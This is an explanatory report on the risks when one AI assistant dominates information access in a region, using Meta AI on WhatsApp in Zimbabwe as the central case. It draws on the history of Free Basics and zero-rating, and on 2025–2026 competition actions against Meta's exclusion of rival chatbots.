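# Risks When One AI Assistant Dominates Access to Information in a Region

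## What it means for one AI assistant to be a region's main source of information

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot built on a language model, such as Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek. In some places most people get news, health advice and public information through one cheap or preinstalled service. When that service has a built-in assistant, one company's model can end up answering many of the questions that people there would otherwise take to a search engine, a radio programme or a clinic. Events in Zimbabwe in January 2026 show how this can happen.

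Many Zimbabweans get online with a WhatsApp bundle, a cheap mobile plan for using Meta's messaging app. The data cannot open a web page or any other app, according to *WhatsApp on a Budget*, a customer guide from the payment firm Paynow. Econet, one of the country's mobile operators, sells these bundles by the day, week and month. Data for the whole internet costs more. In April 2026, 5 gigabytes cost about US$9 from Econet and US$7 from its rival NetOne, according to NewsDay's *Data consumption keeps MNOs afloat as costs surge* (2026).

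Until 15 January 2026, people on these bundles could still use ChatGPT, which OpenAI had run as a WhatsApp contact since December 2024. According to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025), more than 50 million people had used it there, and the company was leaving only because WhatsApp had changed its terms. Microsoft's assistant left on the same day, according to the company's *Copilot is leaving WhatsApp and other messaging apps*. People who could afford only WhatsApp then had Meta AI as their only major assistant, because no other remained in the app and neither Econet nor NetOne sold a bundle for the separate ChatGPT app, according to *ChatGPT No Longer Available on WhatsApp* (2026) by the Zimbabwean technology site Techzim.

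The number of people this describes is uncertain. Techzim writes of millions who rely on WhatsApp bundles, in Zimbabwe and across Africa, but gives no national count. *POTRAZ Q4 2025 Report*, a podcast by Danny that Guy (2026), summarises the telecoms regulator's report for that quarter, which put WhatsApp at one in every five megabytes of mobile data. The other four fifths went elsewhere, though a few heavy video viewers could account for much of that. The regulator also counted 13.25 million active data subscriptions, or 84.55% internet penetration, but that figure presumably includes people whose data opens only one app.

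### The gateway and the assistant inside it

A gateway is the service through which most people in a place reach information, whoever produced that information. For people on WhatsApp bundles, the gateway is WhatsApp, as it was before chatbots arrived there. In January 2026 the gateway stayed the same, but the number of assistants available through it fell from several to one. A single gateway can also offer many assistants. In Bangladesh, the operator Grameenphone sells one subscription, paid from the customer's phone credit, that covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek among others, according to Telecompaper's *Grameenphone integrates major AI models into MyGP platform with OneAI launch*.

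With full internet access, an AI assistant is one tool beside a search engine and a newspaper's website, but for someone with only a WhatsApp bundle, it is the nearest thing to a search engine. Techzim's *WhatsApp's new AI Studio might just be the gateway to the internet* (2025), published nine months before ChatGPT left WhatsApp, suggested with some enthusiasm that Meta AI could take over the role of Google Search for people who could afford nothing else, and give them a "watered down internet experience".

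An AI assistant can be "dominant" in usage share or in attention share. Usage share is the fraction of a region's AI assistant users who use a given assistant. Attention share is the fraction of people's information that one source supplies, averaged over the population. Suppose 18% of a country's adults use an assistant, all of them the same one, and it supplies a tenth of what those users learn about the world. Its usage share is 100%, but its attention share is 1.8%, so an assistant with no rivals can still supply less of a population's information than radio does. The 18% in this example is close to the world average. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of working-age people used AI in that quarter.

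### Four routes to dominance

Price is the most visible way for one assistant to become a region's main source of information. Mobile operators have begun zero-rating assistants, which means not charging for the data they use. Within a month of the launch in Türkiye, more than a million Vodafone customers activated ChatGPT packages that use none of their data allowance (Telecompaper, *Vodafone Turkiye tops 1 million ChatGPT package users in one month*). Google announced a similar arrangement for Africa with Cassava Technologies, a company in the wider Econet group, offering "eligible users" the Gemini app without data charges and six months of a paid plan for free (Woodward, 2025, *Partnering with Cassava Technologies to bring Gemini to millions across Africa*).

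A free subscription to an AI assistant may not include free data, which matters more to the poorest users. From May 2026 Econet offered its Zimbabwean customers six free months of Gemini, according to NewsDay's *Econet launches dedicated AI unit to drive digital transformation*, but a customer with only a WhatsApp bundle cannot open the app unless the data is free too. Free offers also end. ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid tier that OpenAI gave away in India for a year from November 2025, renews at ₹399 a month unless the customer cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026).

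Zero-rating need not favour a company's own product. South African law obliges the major operators to zero-rate information and services of social value (Baldock, 2026, *Deadline looms for mobile network operators to implement their zero-rating obligations*). Zimbabwe's communications minister, Tatenda Mavetera, has called for free data for education, health and agriculture. How zero-rating affects dominance depends on who chooses the zero-rated services.

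Preinstallation reaches people who never choose an assistant. Meta AI appeared in WhatsApp as a button that users could ignore but not remove, according to Africa Briefing's *Meta AI lands in WhatsApp*. People in Sub-Saharan Africa enter 93% of their Meta AI prompts through WhatsApp, according to research by the consultancy Public First reported in *Meta Platforms Contribute $820m to Nigeria's Economy* (Ojuokaiye, 2026). This figure doesn't measure how many people in the region use ChatGPT or Gemini instead.

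The third route is to keep rivals out. AI providers had reached WhatsApp's users through the WhatsApp Business API, which companies use to connect their services to the app. Meta's new terms closed it to companies whose product is the chatbot itself, though a bank or an airline may still run a customer-service bot (The Decoder, *Meta removes rival chatbots from WhatsApp*). Regulators have contested the ban, and in June 2026 the EU ordered Meta to readmit its rivals. Meta said it would appeal (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*).

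A government can also make one assistant dominant by adopting it in schools and government offices or by blocking its competitors. In China, for example, ChatGPT is unavailable, partly because the authorities block it and partly because OpenAI does not offer it there. This leaves the market to Chinese assistants such as DeepSeek.

These routes combined in Zimbabwe. The WhatsApp bundle made the assistant cheaper to use than its rivals, the button made it easy to find, and the new terms removed the competition. Only the new terms were a decision about AI assistants and their rivals, and operators had priced the bundles for messaging.

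### How an assistant produces an answer

Suppose a parent in Masvingo, a city in southern Zimbabwe, asks an AI assistant how much sugar and salt to stir into a litre of clean water for a child with diarrhoea. The standard answer is six level teaspoons of sugar and half a level teaspoon of salt. Swapping the two amounts would be dangerous. Four things shape the assistant's reply, and a mistake in some of them would reach more people than a mistake in others.

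The model's training data comes first. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of a word is. The developer collects an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts the function's internal numbers until its predictions are good. The model contains the recipe for the sugar and salt solution only in the sense that these numbers make the right words likely. The same numbers produce every user's answers, so if the training text was wrong or thin on some subject, the weakness affects users in every country and usually lasts until the developer corrects or replaces the model.

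Training is also where language matters most. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Shona, which most Zimbabweans speak, is usually considered one. Meta AI launched in English in Zimbabwe and six other African countries, according to Bizcommunity's *Meta slides AI assistant into DMs in 7 African countries*. Public First's *Accelerating Digital Transformation* (2026), a report with a foreword by Meta, acknowledges that most AI models do not support African languages.

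Next the developer tunes the model. Staff or contractors write sample answers, people or other models rate the replies, and further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. This turns a text predictor into something that answers questions. It also settles matters of judgement, such as whether the parent gets the recipe or only advice to see a doctor, how the assistant treats a disputed election, and which requests it refuses. These decisions affect every user of the model, though the people who made them may never have thought about Zimbabwe.

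The provider then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that shape its answers. Users normally do not see it. It might require a warning after medical advice or forbid comment on candidates for office. The provider can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, so one edited sentence can change the replies to millions of people the same afternoon. Corrections can spread just as quickly. Providers can also write different instructions for different countries, which makes the system prompt the easiest place for a government to ask for a change.

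For some questions, the assistant also searches the web and gives the model extracts from a few pages to use in its reply. This can correct outdated facts and supply missing ones. It can also bring in a bad page, which exposes everyone whose question triggers the same search to its errors until the page or its ranking changes. Retrieval affects users less uniformly than training does, because two people who word the same question differently may get different pages.

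The rest of the process varies from person to person. The software picks each word partly at random, the user's wording affects the answer, and Meta AI, as Africa Briefing describes, keeps details from earlier chats to personalise its replies. An error at this stage may affect one parent but not a neighbour. If the error comes from training, tuning or the system prompt, the neighbour will probably get it too, so asking the same assistant on a second phone is a poor check.

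The earliest steps in building an assistant can affect people who don't use it. Meta has let other developers build on its Llama models, which also powered Meta AI when it spread through WhatsApp. One product built on Llama is Foondamate, a South African study assistant on WhatsApp and Messenger that has served over 3 million students, according to Public First. Its makers can tune the model and write their own instructions, but they start from Meta's training, so Foondamate probably inherits some of the gaps in that training.

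### A platform carries many speakers and an assistant gives one answer

The best-known problems with dominant gateways to information come from platforms such as Facebook and WhatsApp, which carry what other people write. If someone posts a false cure in a family group, the others can see who sent it, and a cousin who is a nurse can object in a reply they will also see. The company that runs the platform chooses what to show or limit, but it did not write the message.

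An assistant may draw on thousands of authors, but the user receives one reply in a single voice, usually in a private chat where nobody else sees it. Some replies link to sources, but the links are of little use to someone whose data bundle covers only WhatsApp. People can, however, tag Meta AI in a group, where everyone sees the reply. Meta's AI Studio also lets users create their own characters, including an astrologer that Techzim tried and enjoyed, but these characters are not independent sources if they all run on one company's models.

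Ordinary WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, meaning only the people in a conversation can read them, so not even Meta can read a rumour as it passes from group to group. Chats with Meta AI lack that protection, and Meta may use them to train its systems, according to Africa Briefing. Meta is therefore in a position to see a wrong answer repeated across a whole country and correct it at the source, which was never possible with a forwarded rumour. Journalists, health ministries and users can see only their own chats.

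This difference limits what the older cases can teach. Three often come up in arguments about assistants: Free Basics, Facebook's scheme for offering a few selected websites without data charges; the false stories that spread on WhatsApp; and Facebook's role in the violence in Myanmar. All three involved platforms or the price of access. Dominance by an assistant is newer and much less studied, so any lesson drawn from these cases is an inference.

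### Three positions and five disputed questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. One position is that free access through a single provider is better than no access. Woodward, a Google vice-president, argues that the cost of the tools and the fear of running out of data hold AI back in Africa, and a data-free assistant removes both. A second position accepts cheap access of this kind but wants it to include rival assistants, so that a person with a WhatsApp bundle can choose. A third is that a region needs its own assistant, built around its languages and institutions. GSMA (2025), the mobile operators' trade association, announced that operators including MTN, Orange and Vodacom had joined language groups in October 2025 to develop African AI. The idea is also popular. In a Public First survey, 81% of online adults in Sub-Saharan Africa said that AI products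 developed in the region would be important for its economic growth.

These positions differ on five questions. How dominant is any assistant in practice, and by which measure? Do errors spread further when everyone asks the same model? How much worse are the answers in low-resource languages? Whose values do the answers reflect, and do users adopt them? Who is responsible when an answer causes harm?

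## The case for free access through a single provider

One argument for free access through a single provider is that people who are offline because they cannot afford data are better off with a free service that opens part of the internet, even if one company chooses which part. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made this case in a white paper in August 2013, when about five billion people were not online. According to Nothias (2020), in *Access granted*, a history of Facebook's free-access scheme in Africa, he presented connectivity as a human right and a cause of economic growth, and wrote that Facebook might not profit from these users for a very long time.

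Mobile operators would have to pay for the data, so Zuckerberg gave them a commercial reason to take part. At an industry congress in February 2014, he told them that people stayed offline partly because data was expensive and partly because they did not yet know what the internet offered. He argued that people could try a few services for free, and that many would then buy data for the rest. His interviewer called the product a "gateway drug". The services would contain only text, which kept the operators' costs low. Zuckerberg said that tests in the Philippines and Paraguay had brought in more subscribers and raised consumption.

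Google now makes much the same case for AI. When announcing data-free Gemini, Woodward imagined African students asking it questions at any hour without watching their data use.

If the argument is right, a free service should bring new people online, and those people should later move on to the open internet. Free Basics, the app that came out of Zuckerberg's plan, provides a fair amount of evidence on both predictions.

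### From Internet.org to Free Basics

Facebook had already zero-rated itself through Facebook Zero, a text-only version of the site that started in May 2010 with 50 operators in 45 countries. The company presented Facebook Zero as a business venture. Days after the white paper, it launched Internet.org with six other technology companies and presented it as philanthropy. The Internet.org app first appeared in Zambia in July 2014, on Airtel's network. It offered 13 services without data charges, including Facebook, Google, Wikipedia, a maternal health site, a local job portal and a women's rights organisation. Tanzania, Kenya and Ghana followed within six months.

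At first Facebook chose which services its Internet.org app offered. In May 2015, after complaints in India, it opened the app to any site that met its technical rules. That September it renamed the app Free Basics and added dozens of services (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Facebook renames its controversial free Internet app, adds dozens of new services*). Critics had objected that the old name sounded like a charity and promised the whole internet.

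The technical rules excluded JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive, because many target users had very basic phones. In *Leveraging Facebook's Free Basics Engine for Web Service Deployment in Developing Regions*, Singh, Nanda and colleagues tested the admission process by submitting their own sites. Facebook approved a textbook site in two days and a news aggregator in two weeks, raising only technical objections. The researchers found no barrier to legitimate content, but noted that none of their sites was controversial, so the test could not show how Facebook would treat a controversial one.

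Everything a Free Basics user opened passed through Facebook's servers. Sen, Ahmad and colleagues traced the route in *Inside the Walled Garden* by loading their own sites from phones in Pakistan and South Africa. A request from Pakistan usually went to a Facebook server in Frankfurt, then to another in Sweden or Oregon, and then to the website. Facebook limited this traffic to about 150 kilobits per second, and the operators probably slowed it further. On the Pakistani network Zong, the median speed was 20 kilobits per second, so a 100-kilobyte page would take 40 seconds to load. Paid access on the same SIM card was 4 to 12 times as fast. The operators' throttling surprised the Free Basics team when the researchers presented their results at Facebook's headquarters.

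The route also gave Facebook a record of what people did on every site in the app, even if they had not logged in to Facebook, according to Global Voices' *Can Facebook Connect the Next Billion?* (2017). Global Voices, a network of citizen journalists and activists, suspected that Facebook limited the service partly to increase its ability to profit from such data, but had no direct evidence of this.

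### India's ban and the argument over net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without charging more for some sites than for others. Free Basics violated it by design, because the price of data depended on the site. In India, where only 15% of people were online in 2013, the service became the subject of a national dispute. The operator Reliance Communications began offering Internet.org there in February 2015. An informal group of developers, journalists and lawyers campaigned against it under the name Save the Internet, and several Indian companies, including the broadcaster NDTV, pulled out of the app.

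The campaigners argued that Facebook would decide what the poorest users could see, and that an Indian start-up outside the app would have to compete with free rivals inside it. Sixty-seven digital rights groups from around the world signed an open letter that raised the same worries about competition, and others about privacy and security. Zuckerberg replied that net neutrality did not conflict with connecting more people, and that an internet most people could not join was not an equal one. Facebook also bought national advertising and prompted its Indian users to send the regulator a pre-written email of support. The regulator complained that Facebook had not passed on to users the four questions in the regulator's consultation paper, so the emails did not answer them.

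On 8 February 2016 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India barred operators from charging different prices for data based on content. It exempted closed networks and emergency services and set fines of up to 5 million rupees, then about US$74,000, according to Fortune (2016). Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India three days later.

The regulator acted mainly because it saw a threat to an open network. The scholarly article *Beyond 'zero sum'* objects that the ban removed possible benefits for millions of poor Indians, and calls for rules based on evidence about particular schemes. The Web Foundation (2016), which campaigns for an open web, had told the regulator that India could solve its access problems without zero-rating, but acknowledged that the balance might differ in countries with fewer resources.

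Later events in India support the Web Foundation's view of that country. In September 2016 a new operator, Reliance Jio, entered the market with months of free, unrestricted data, and prices fell steeply. But Jio's owner had planned the investment long before the ban, and few smaller or poorer countries could attract one that large. Jio's rise also helped reduce the number of competing operators, so India avoided depending on one app partly by depending more on a few networks.

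The Indian rule would presumably forbid a zero-rated assistant too. It does not seem to cover a free subscription if the customer still pays for data, as with the year of ChatGPT Go that OpenAI gave away in India. A regulator that looks only at the price of data could therefore miss one of the main ways AI companies now subsidise their assistants.

### Spread and decline

Free Basics continued elsewhere after India banned it. By making a computer appear to connect from other countries, Nothias found the service live in 28 African countries in July 2019, and 32 had offered it at some point. It met much less resistance there. Facebook was advertising it more quietly and working more with civil society groups. Through a South African foundation, the company helped 100 organisations, from UN agencies to local charities, build Free Basics versions of their sites. Digital rights groups were busy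 with government internet shutdowns. In early 2016, the Ugandan entrepreneur Sherifah Tumusiime planned to write a post on the dangers of Free Basics, but wrote instead about the government blocking social media on election day.

The African think tank Research ICT Africa also defended zero-rating. In 2016 it argued that the practice helped first-time and price-sensitive users, and that regulators should allow it where it increased competition, for instance when a smaller operator used it to challenge the market leader. Airtel, Facebook's main partner in Africa, was generally not the largest operator in its markets. This defence is weaker when a dominant operator makes the offer, which matters in a country like Zimbabwe, where Econet leads.

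Governments could also stop a free service that depended on a single provider. Egypt ended Free Basics in December 2015, after about two months, reportedly because Facebook would not let the state monitor its users. In Zimbabwe, the operator Telecel planned to launch the app in January 2016, but the government bought a majority stake in Telecel shortly before. The app never launched there, which Nothias thinks was probably because of the repressive political climate.

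Free Basics later shrank, mostly for commercial reasons. The Outline reported that by 2018 it had closed in several countries, including Myanmar, where Facebook faced accusations over its part in ethnic violence, and that the operator Digicel gave "commercial reasons" for dropping it. Meta has also closed Express Wi-Fi, a separate scheme that sold access to the full internet in 30 countries, from about 15 cents for 100 megabytes, according to Engadget's *Meta is winding down its low-cost WiFi program for developing countries*. The Free Basics app was still on Google's app store in 2026, but its listing there doesn't show how many operators still pay for its data, and Meta publishes no count of its users.

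Wikipedia Zero is a useful comparison because a charity ran it. From 2012 the Wikimedia Foundation persuaded 97 operators in 72 countries to carry Wikipedia without data charges, making it available to about 800 million people. Open-internet campaigners criticised it on the same grounds as Facebook's scheme, and Chile's regulator ended both kinds of free offer in 2014. The Foundation closed the programme in 2018, citing falling interest among users and operators, cheaper data, and low awareness in the target countries, where free access did little for the many people who had never heard of Wikipedia.

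### Did free access bring new people online?

Facebook reported that Internet.org had brought 40 million people online by November 2016 and almost 100 million by 2018. In Egypt, it claimed more than a million previously unconnected users by the time the service closed, according to Fortune (2015). These are the company's own counts, and they cannot show how many of these people would have come online anyway as phones and data got cheaper.

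The best independent numbers come from the Alliance for Affordable Internet's *The Impacts of Emerging Mobile Data Services in Developing Countries* (2016). The Alliance is a coalition that the Web Foundation started, with Google among its sponsors. In the winter of 2015–16 it surveyed 1,000 mobile internet users in each of eight countries: Colombia, Peru, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, India, Bangladesh and the Philippines. Respondents answered in their phone's browser and received airtime in return. The Alliance weighted the answers by each operator's market share.

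Ten per cent of respondents had ever used a zero-rated service, and 4% relied on one as their main way online. Only 12% of those who had used one had started using the internet that way. The figure was highest in Peru, at 22%. So the first prediction looks weak, at least among these respondents. The 12% is roughly 100 people, since about 800 of the 8,000 respondents had used a zero-rated service, and it covers every kind of zero-rating, including free WhatsApp and Wikipedia Zero.

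The sample probably lowers this number. The Alliance surveyed people who already used the internet on a phone, and more than 60% of them had at least some college education. It acknowledged that a survey of poorer or rural people might find more zero-rating. Some people also use the internet without recognising it. In surveys reported in 2015, 11% of Indonesians who used Facebook said they did not use the internet, and 65% of Nigerians agreed that "Facebook is the Internet".

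A small share can still be a lot of people. If the 12% rate held for the 100 million people Facebook counted in 2018, about 12 million of them would have first come online through the scheme. This is my own calculation, and it gives only an order of magnitude because the 12% comes from a different group of users.

The survey results appear more favorable to Facebook on the second prediction. Of everyone who had used zero-rating, 28% had stopped and now paid for data, and another 35% used a paid plan alongside the free one. The remaining 37% used only the free service or public Wi-Fi. But 88% had been online before they tried zero-rating, and many of them were probably already paying for data, so the 63% with a paid plan probably overstates how many people zero-rating led to pay. The sample also leaves out anyone who tried a free service and then went offline, which makes moving to paid data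 look more common than it was.

Later research points to the same conclusion. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and opposes zero-rating, paid for studies by Research ICT Africa, the Asian think tank LIRNEasia and a third group. Mozilla's *Can digital literacy and Equal Rating solutions help connect the unconnected?* describes the studies. Mozilla announced the result as evidence that zero-rating was not an on-ramp to the internet. Mozilla had an interest in that conclusion, but Research ICT Africa had spoken in favor of zero-rating a year earlier.

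If few users were new, operators must have gained something else. In Ghana, Airtel advertised free Facebook to attract subscribers, according to Global Voices' *Is Free Basics Really Bringing More Africans Online?* (2017), and operators' staff described it as a way to win customers from each other. The Alliance thought that zero-rated plans mostly helped people stay online, for example when their credit ran out. This is perhaps the best-supported benefit, and it matters to someone who needs to read a health page in the last week of the month. But it is smaller than the one Zuckerberg promised, and providing it does not require a company to choose the websites.

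The phones of Free Basics users suggest a similar mixture. Sen and colleagues counted 47,000 visitors to their sites between September 2016 and January 2017. About 28% of requests came from very basic browsers (about half in Pakistan). About 40% came from modern smartphones with full browsers, whose owners were less likely to be the poor first-time users that Facebook described.

### What the free service contained

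In spring 2017 Global Voices had contributors in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines test the app against a shared list of benchmarks. No version met local language needs. In Pakistan and the Philippines, which both have dozens of languages, the app came in only one local language. It had no email service and few independent local news sources.

The Ghanaian version of the app put 17 services on its main screen, most of them from the United States or Europe, and offered no government or public service sites. It included Microsoft's Bing search engine, but almost every search result led to a notice that data charges applied. A tester in Kenya who tapped on a job site in the menu was immediately asked to pay for data. Nieman Lab's *What hath Facebook wrought?* (2017) reports that in Mexico, the only local site on the first screen belonged to the foundation of Carlos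 Slim, whose company was the operator carrying the app. In the Philippines, customers of one operator got the BBC, while customers of the other got Reuters.

Facebook replied that the study contained significant inaccuracies and relied on a small group in a few countries. Its complaint about size is fair, since one or two testers per country can show what the app contained but not how people used it. The larger audit by Singh and colleagues, which collected lists of services automatically through participants in 15 countries, also partly supports Facebook. It found that Bangladesh gained 179 English-language services between May 2016 and January 2017, and that 80% of all services appeared in only one or two countries, which suggests that local developers were building for local users. But in five of the countries, including Kenya and Zambia, every service was in English or French.

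The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. Facebook started new users on a screen with a few services and put the rest, including most of the local material, in a long list further in. Admission to Free Basics was fairly open, but placement on the first screen was not, and Facebook declined to explain to Global Voices how it decided which sites went first.

Global Voices accepted that some internet is better than none, but objected that most of the limits were artificial. The phone data partly contradict this, because many users could load only pages without video or JavaScript. But nothing about a basic phone required the app to leave out email or a rival social network.

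### What changes when the free service is an AI assistant

A zero-rated assistant avoids the worst fault of Free Basics. The Ghanaian user could search but could not open the results, whereas an assistant writes out the answer, so the user may not need to open anything else. A student with no money for data gets an explanation of photosynthesis instead of links that cost money to open. The first half of the argument, that limited access beats none, looks stronger for an assistant than for a menu of websites. This is an inference from how the two services work, since nobody seems to have run a survey like the Alliance's on people whose only free service is an assistant.

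The other half looks weaker. In the Alliance's survey, the most common reason for starting a paid plan after using a free one, given by 34%, was to reach sites or apps that the free one left out. An assistant that summarises those sites gives its users less reason to pay for access. They could be satisfied enough never to buy a paid plan, and would then depend on one company's model for far longer than Zuckerberg's "taste" of the internet implied. They would also have trouble checking its answers, because opening its links would still cost money.

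The terms of these offers matter, and the announcement of the Google and Cassava deal in November 2025 left several unspecified. Woodward named no countries or mobile operators, did not define the "eligible users" who would get data-free Gemini, and gave no end date for the free data. Econet has since offered free months of Gemini in Zimbabwe, but the argument concerns free data, and it is unclear how many people have received it.

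Google and Facebook have both described free-access schemes as a way to reach people who cannot afford the internet, so it is fair to test both in the same way. The test would require counting the people who use the service without paying for data and have no other regular internet access, then checking what they use a year later. Facebook never published such numbers for Free Basics. A regulator could require them as a condition of approving a zero-rated assistant.

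### Several free assistants instead of one

Operators can zero-rate more than one assistant, as Beeline Kyrgyzstan's 2026 plan does with three. A customer on a plan like that can ask a second assistant the same question at no extra cost, and if one provider raises its prices or leaves the country, the others remain. People on WhatsApp bundles in Zimbabwe lost that protection when Meta removed rival chatbots from WhatsApp.

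Zero-rating several assistants therefore keeps the price benefit and removes some of the dependence. The reduction may be small, because many people will probably keep using whichever assistant they tried first, and a second opinion adds little if the models make the same mistakes.

The operator also decides which three assistants to include, and it may choose the three largest or the three that pay. A new assistant built for Kyrgyz speakers would then have to compete with free rivals. Indian campaigners raised the same objection about start-ups outside Free Basics. India's rule would probably forbid the plan however many assistants it covered, because the rule bans charging different prices for different content.

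In Bangladesh, Grameenphone's rival Robi Axiata now also sells an AI subscription, as Tanner reports in *Robi Axiata and Grameenphone join Bangladesh's AI subscription race*. This gives more choice to people who can afford a subscription, but paid subscriptions are not a substitute for free data.

A small free data allowance for the whole internet would avoid favouring some sites over others. When the Alliance asked respondents which restriction they would accept in exchange for free data, 48% preferred a time limit and about a third preferred a data cap. Only 18% chose unlimited use of a few sites, which is how most zero-rating works. All respondents were already online, so they may have valued the open internet more than a newcomer would.

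Such an allowance would cover many answers from a text-based assistant. A 300-word answer takes up about 2 kilobytes. Even if the app's other traffic multiplied that by ten, the Alliance's example cap of 50 megabytes would cover about 2,500 answers. Users could choose any assistant, and could also use the data to open the links in its answers. Voice and images use much more data, and people who cannot read easily will want voice. The provider would also still have to pay for running the models. But for text at least, the cost of data is a weak reason to limit poor users to one assistant.

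Under South Africa's zero-rating duty, companies do not choose which services are free. Operators that won airwaves in a 2022 auction, including MTN, Vodacom and Cell C, must make the websites of public benefit organisations free to use by 15 January 2027, according to Davison (2026), in *Deadline looms for mobile network operators’ zero-rating obligations*. The DG Murray Trust, a foundation, checks which organisations qualify and runs a public register of them, so operators do not each have to vet them. A government could write similar criteria for assistants and require free data for every assistant that met them.

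By August 2026 the major networks had together zero-rated only fifteen of the thousands of organisations that qualify, according to Geekhub's *Zero-rating in South Africa*. During the Covid-19 emergency in 2020, when the law carried real consequences, the same networks zero-rated more than a thousand websites within weeks. The regulator has set no penalty for missing the 2027 deadline, though it can reportedly fine an operator up to 5 million rand for breaking its rules on unused data.

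## The case for opening the gateway to rival assistants

If Meta allows only one assistant in WhatsApp, zero-rating several assistants does nothing for people whose data works only inside the app. Competition authorities and smaller AI firms therefore argue for opening WhatsApp itself. They object to the owner of a dominant service choosing the assistant for all its users, not to cheap access through that service. They want to act early because they think a market is very hard to reopen once one firm dominates it.

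A market tips when one firm gets so far ahead that rivals cannot win users back even with a better product. This could happen on WhatsApp, where Meta AI sits in the search bar. Many people would try it first and never try another, and their conversations would help Meta improve the model, giving them a further reason to stay. Rivals that reached few people would struggle to raise money, and some would close. By the time a court ordered Meta to open the app to other assistants, few might be left.

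Italy's competition authority raised these concerns about placement and data in July 2025, when it opened an investigation into the addition of Meta AI to WhatsApp, according to *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. In an older case that supports the concern about placement, the European Commission, the EU's main competition enforcer, found that Google's deals to preinstall its search engine and browser on Android phones gave manufacturers less reason to install rivals and users less reason to download them. Teresa Ribera, who runs competition policy at the Commission, acknowledged in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that authorities may sometimes have moved too slowly, so that dominant firms became too entrenched to challenge.

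Small firms have the most to lose. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity have other ways to reach people, as ICLE points out, but assistants such as Luzia, Zapia and Poke have no distribution channel of their own. The Interaction Company, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish competitor were the first to complain in Europe, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*.

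### From the October terms to the June order

Meta's new WhatsApp Business terms, published on 15 October 2025, took effect for existing chatbots on 15 January 2026. Italy's competition authority, which was already investigating the Meta AI button, was the first to act. In December 2025 it imposed interim measures, temporary orders issued before a case is decided, that required Meta to suspend its ban on rival chatbots in Italy. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said it would appeal, according to Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*. It also announced that it would charge AI providers wherever the law required it to carry them. Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* reports that from 16 February 2026 Meta charged providers €0.0572 for each reply to an Italian user.

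In Brazil, Luzia and Zapia complained to the competition authority, CADE, in November 2025. CADE's investigators suspended Meta's new terms on 12 January 2026, three days before the ban took effect. Meta went to a federal court, which lifted the suspension on 22 January. The court case is secret, so the public cannot read the judge's reasons (Digital Policy Alert's *Federal District Court suspended Administrative Council for Economic Defense preventive measure*). Meta then asked developers not to offer chatbots to people in Brazil (ChatAI's *Meta to Charge Developers for AI Chatbots on WhatsApp in Italy*).

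On 4 March CADE's appeals tribunal unanimously upheld the measure. A week later Meta began charging for chatbot messages in Brazil. The authority treated the fee as a breach, and in April the tribunal confirmed a daily fine of 250,000 reais (about US$50,000) until Meta complied. Commissioner Carlos Jacques, who led the case, linked the fee to the legal concept of a constructive refusal to deal, in which a company sets terms so costly that they keep rivals out as effectively as a ban. CADE also held that Meta had to give the excluded chatbots a practical way to resume, as well as suspend the terms. Meta replied that the measure had never forbidden charging and that its price was reasonable.

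In Africa the complaint came from AdLegal, a Ugandan consumer group. On 17 February 2026 the competition commission of COMESA, a bloc of 21 states in eastern and southern Africa that includes Kenya, Ethiopia, Egypt, Zambia and Zimbabwe, announced an investigation and a public consultation (Digital Policy Alert, *COMESA Competition and Consumer Commission investigation into Meta Platforms*). Willard Mwemba, the commission's chief executive, said there were reasonable grounds to suspect that the terms had substantially lessened competition. Four months later the commission had not indicated when it would finish or what penalties Meta might face (Natoolo, *COMESA Watchdog Intensifies Probe Into Meta*). It does not appear to have ordered interim measures, so people on WhatsApp bundles in Zimbabwe presumably still have only Meta AI.

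The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December 2025 and told Meta on 9 February 2026 that it might impose interim measures. Meta responded on 4 March by readmitting rivals in Europe for a fee of €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country (ChatAI's *Meta Lets AI Chatbots Run on WhatsApp in Europe* (2026)). In April the Commission objected that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Meta offered a month of free access in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

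Ribera called the fee economically unsustainable for rivals but gave no figures. Meta's list prices support the claim. If someone asked an assistant ten questions a day and got one message back each time, the provider would owe Meta between about €15 and €40 a month for 300 messages. A month of ChatGPT Go in India costs roughly €4. Because Meta charged by the message, a provider that split an answer into three messages paid three times. No company could offer a free assistant on those terms for long, except perhaps to advertise something else.

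On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access to WhatsApp. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

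Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December, and the main investigation has no deadline.

Meta has complied at least in part. ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July, but only in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) (The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*). Meta's published price list for AI providers shows no charge in Italy since 13 May and none in Türkiye since 15 October. It still shows a charge in Brazil, six months after the tribunal confirmed the fine. In August, VC I.A.'s *Ainda é possível usar o ChatGPT no WhatsApp?* (2026), written for Brazilian readers, reported that the ChatGPT service on WhatsApp had ended.

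### What the Commission had to show

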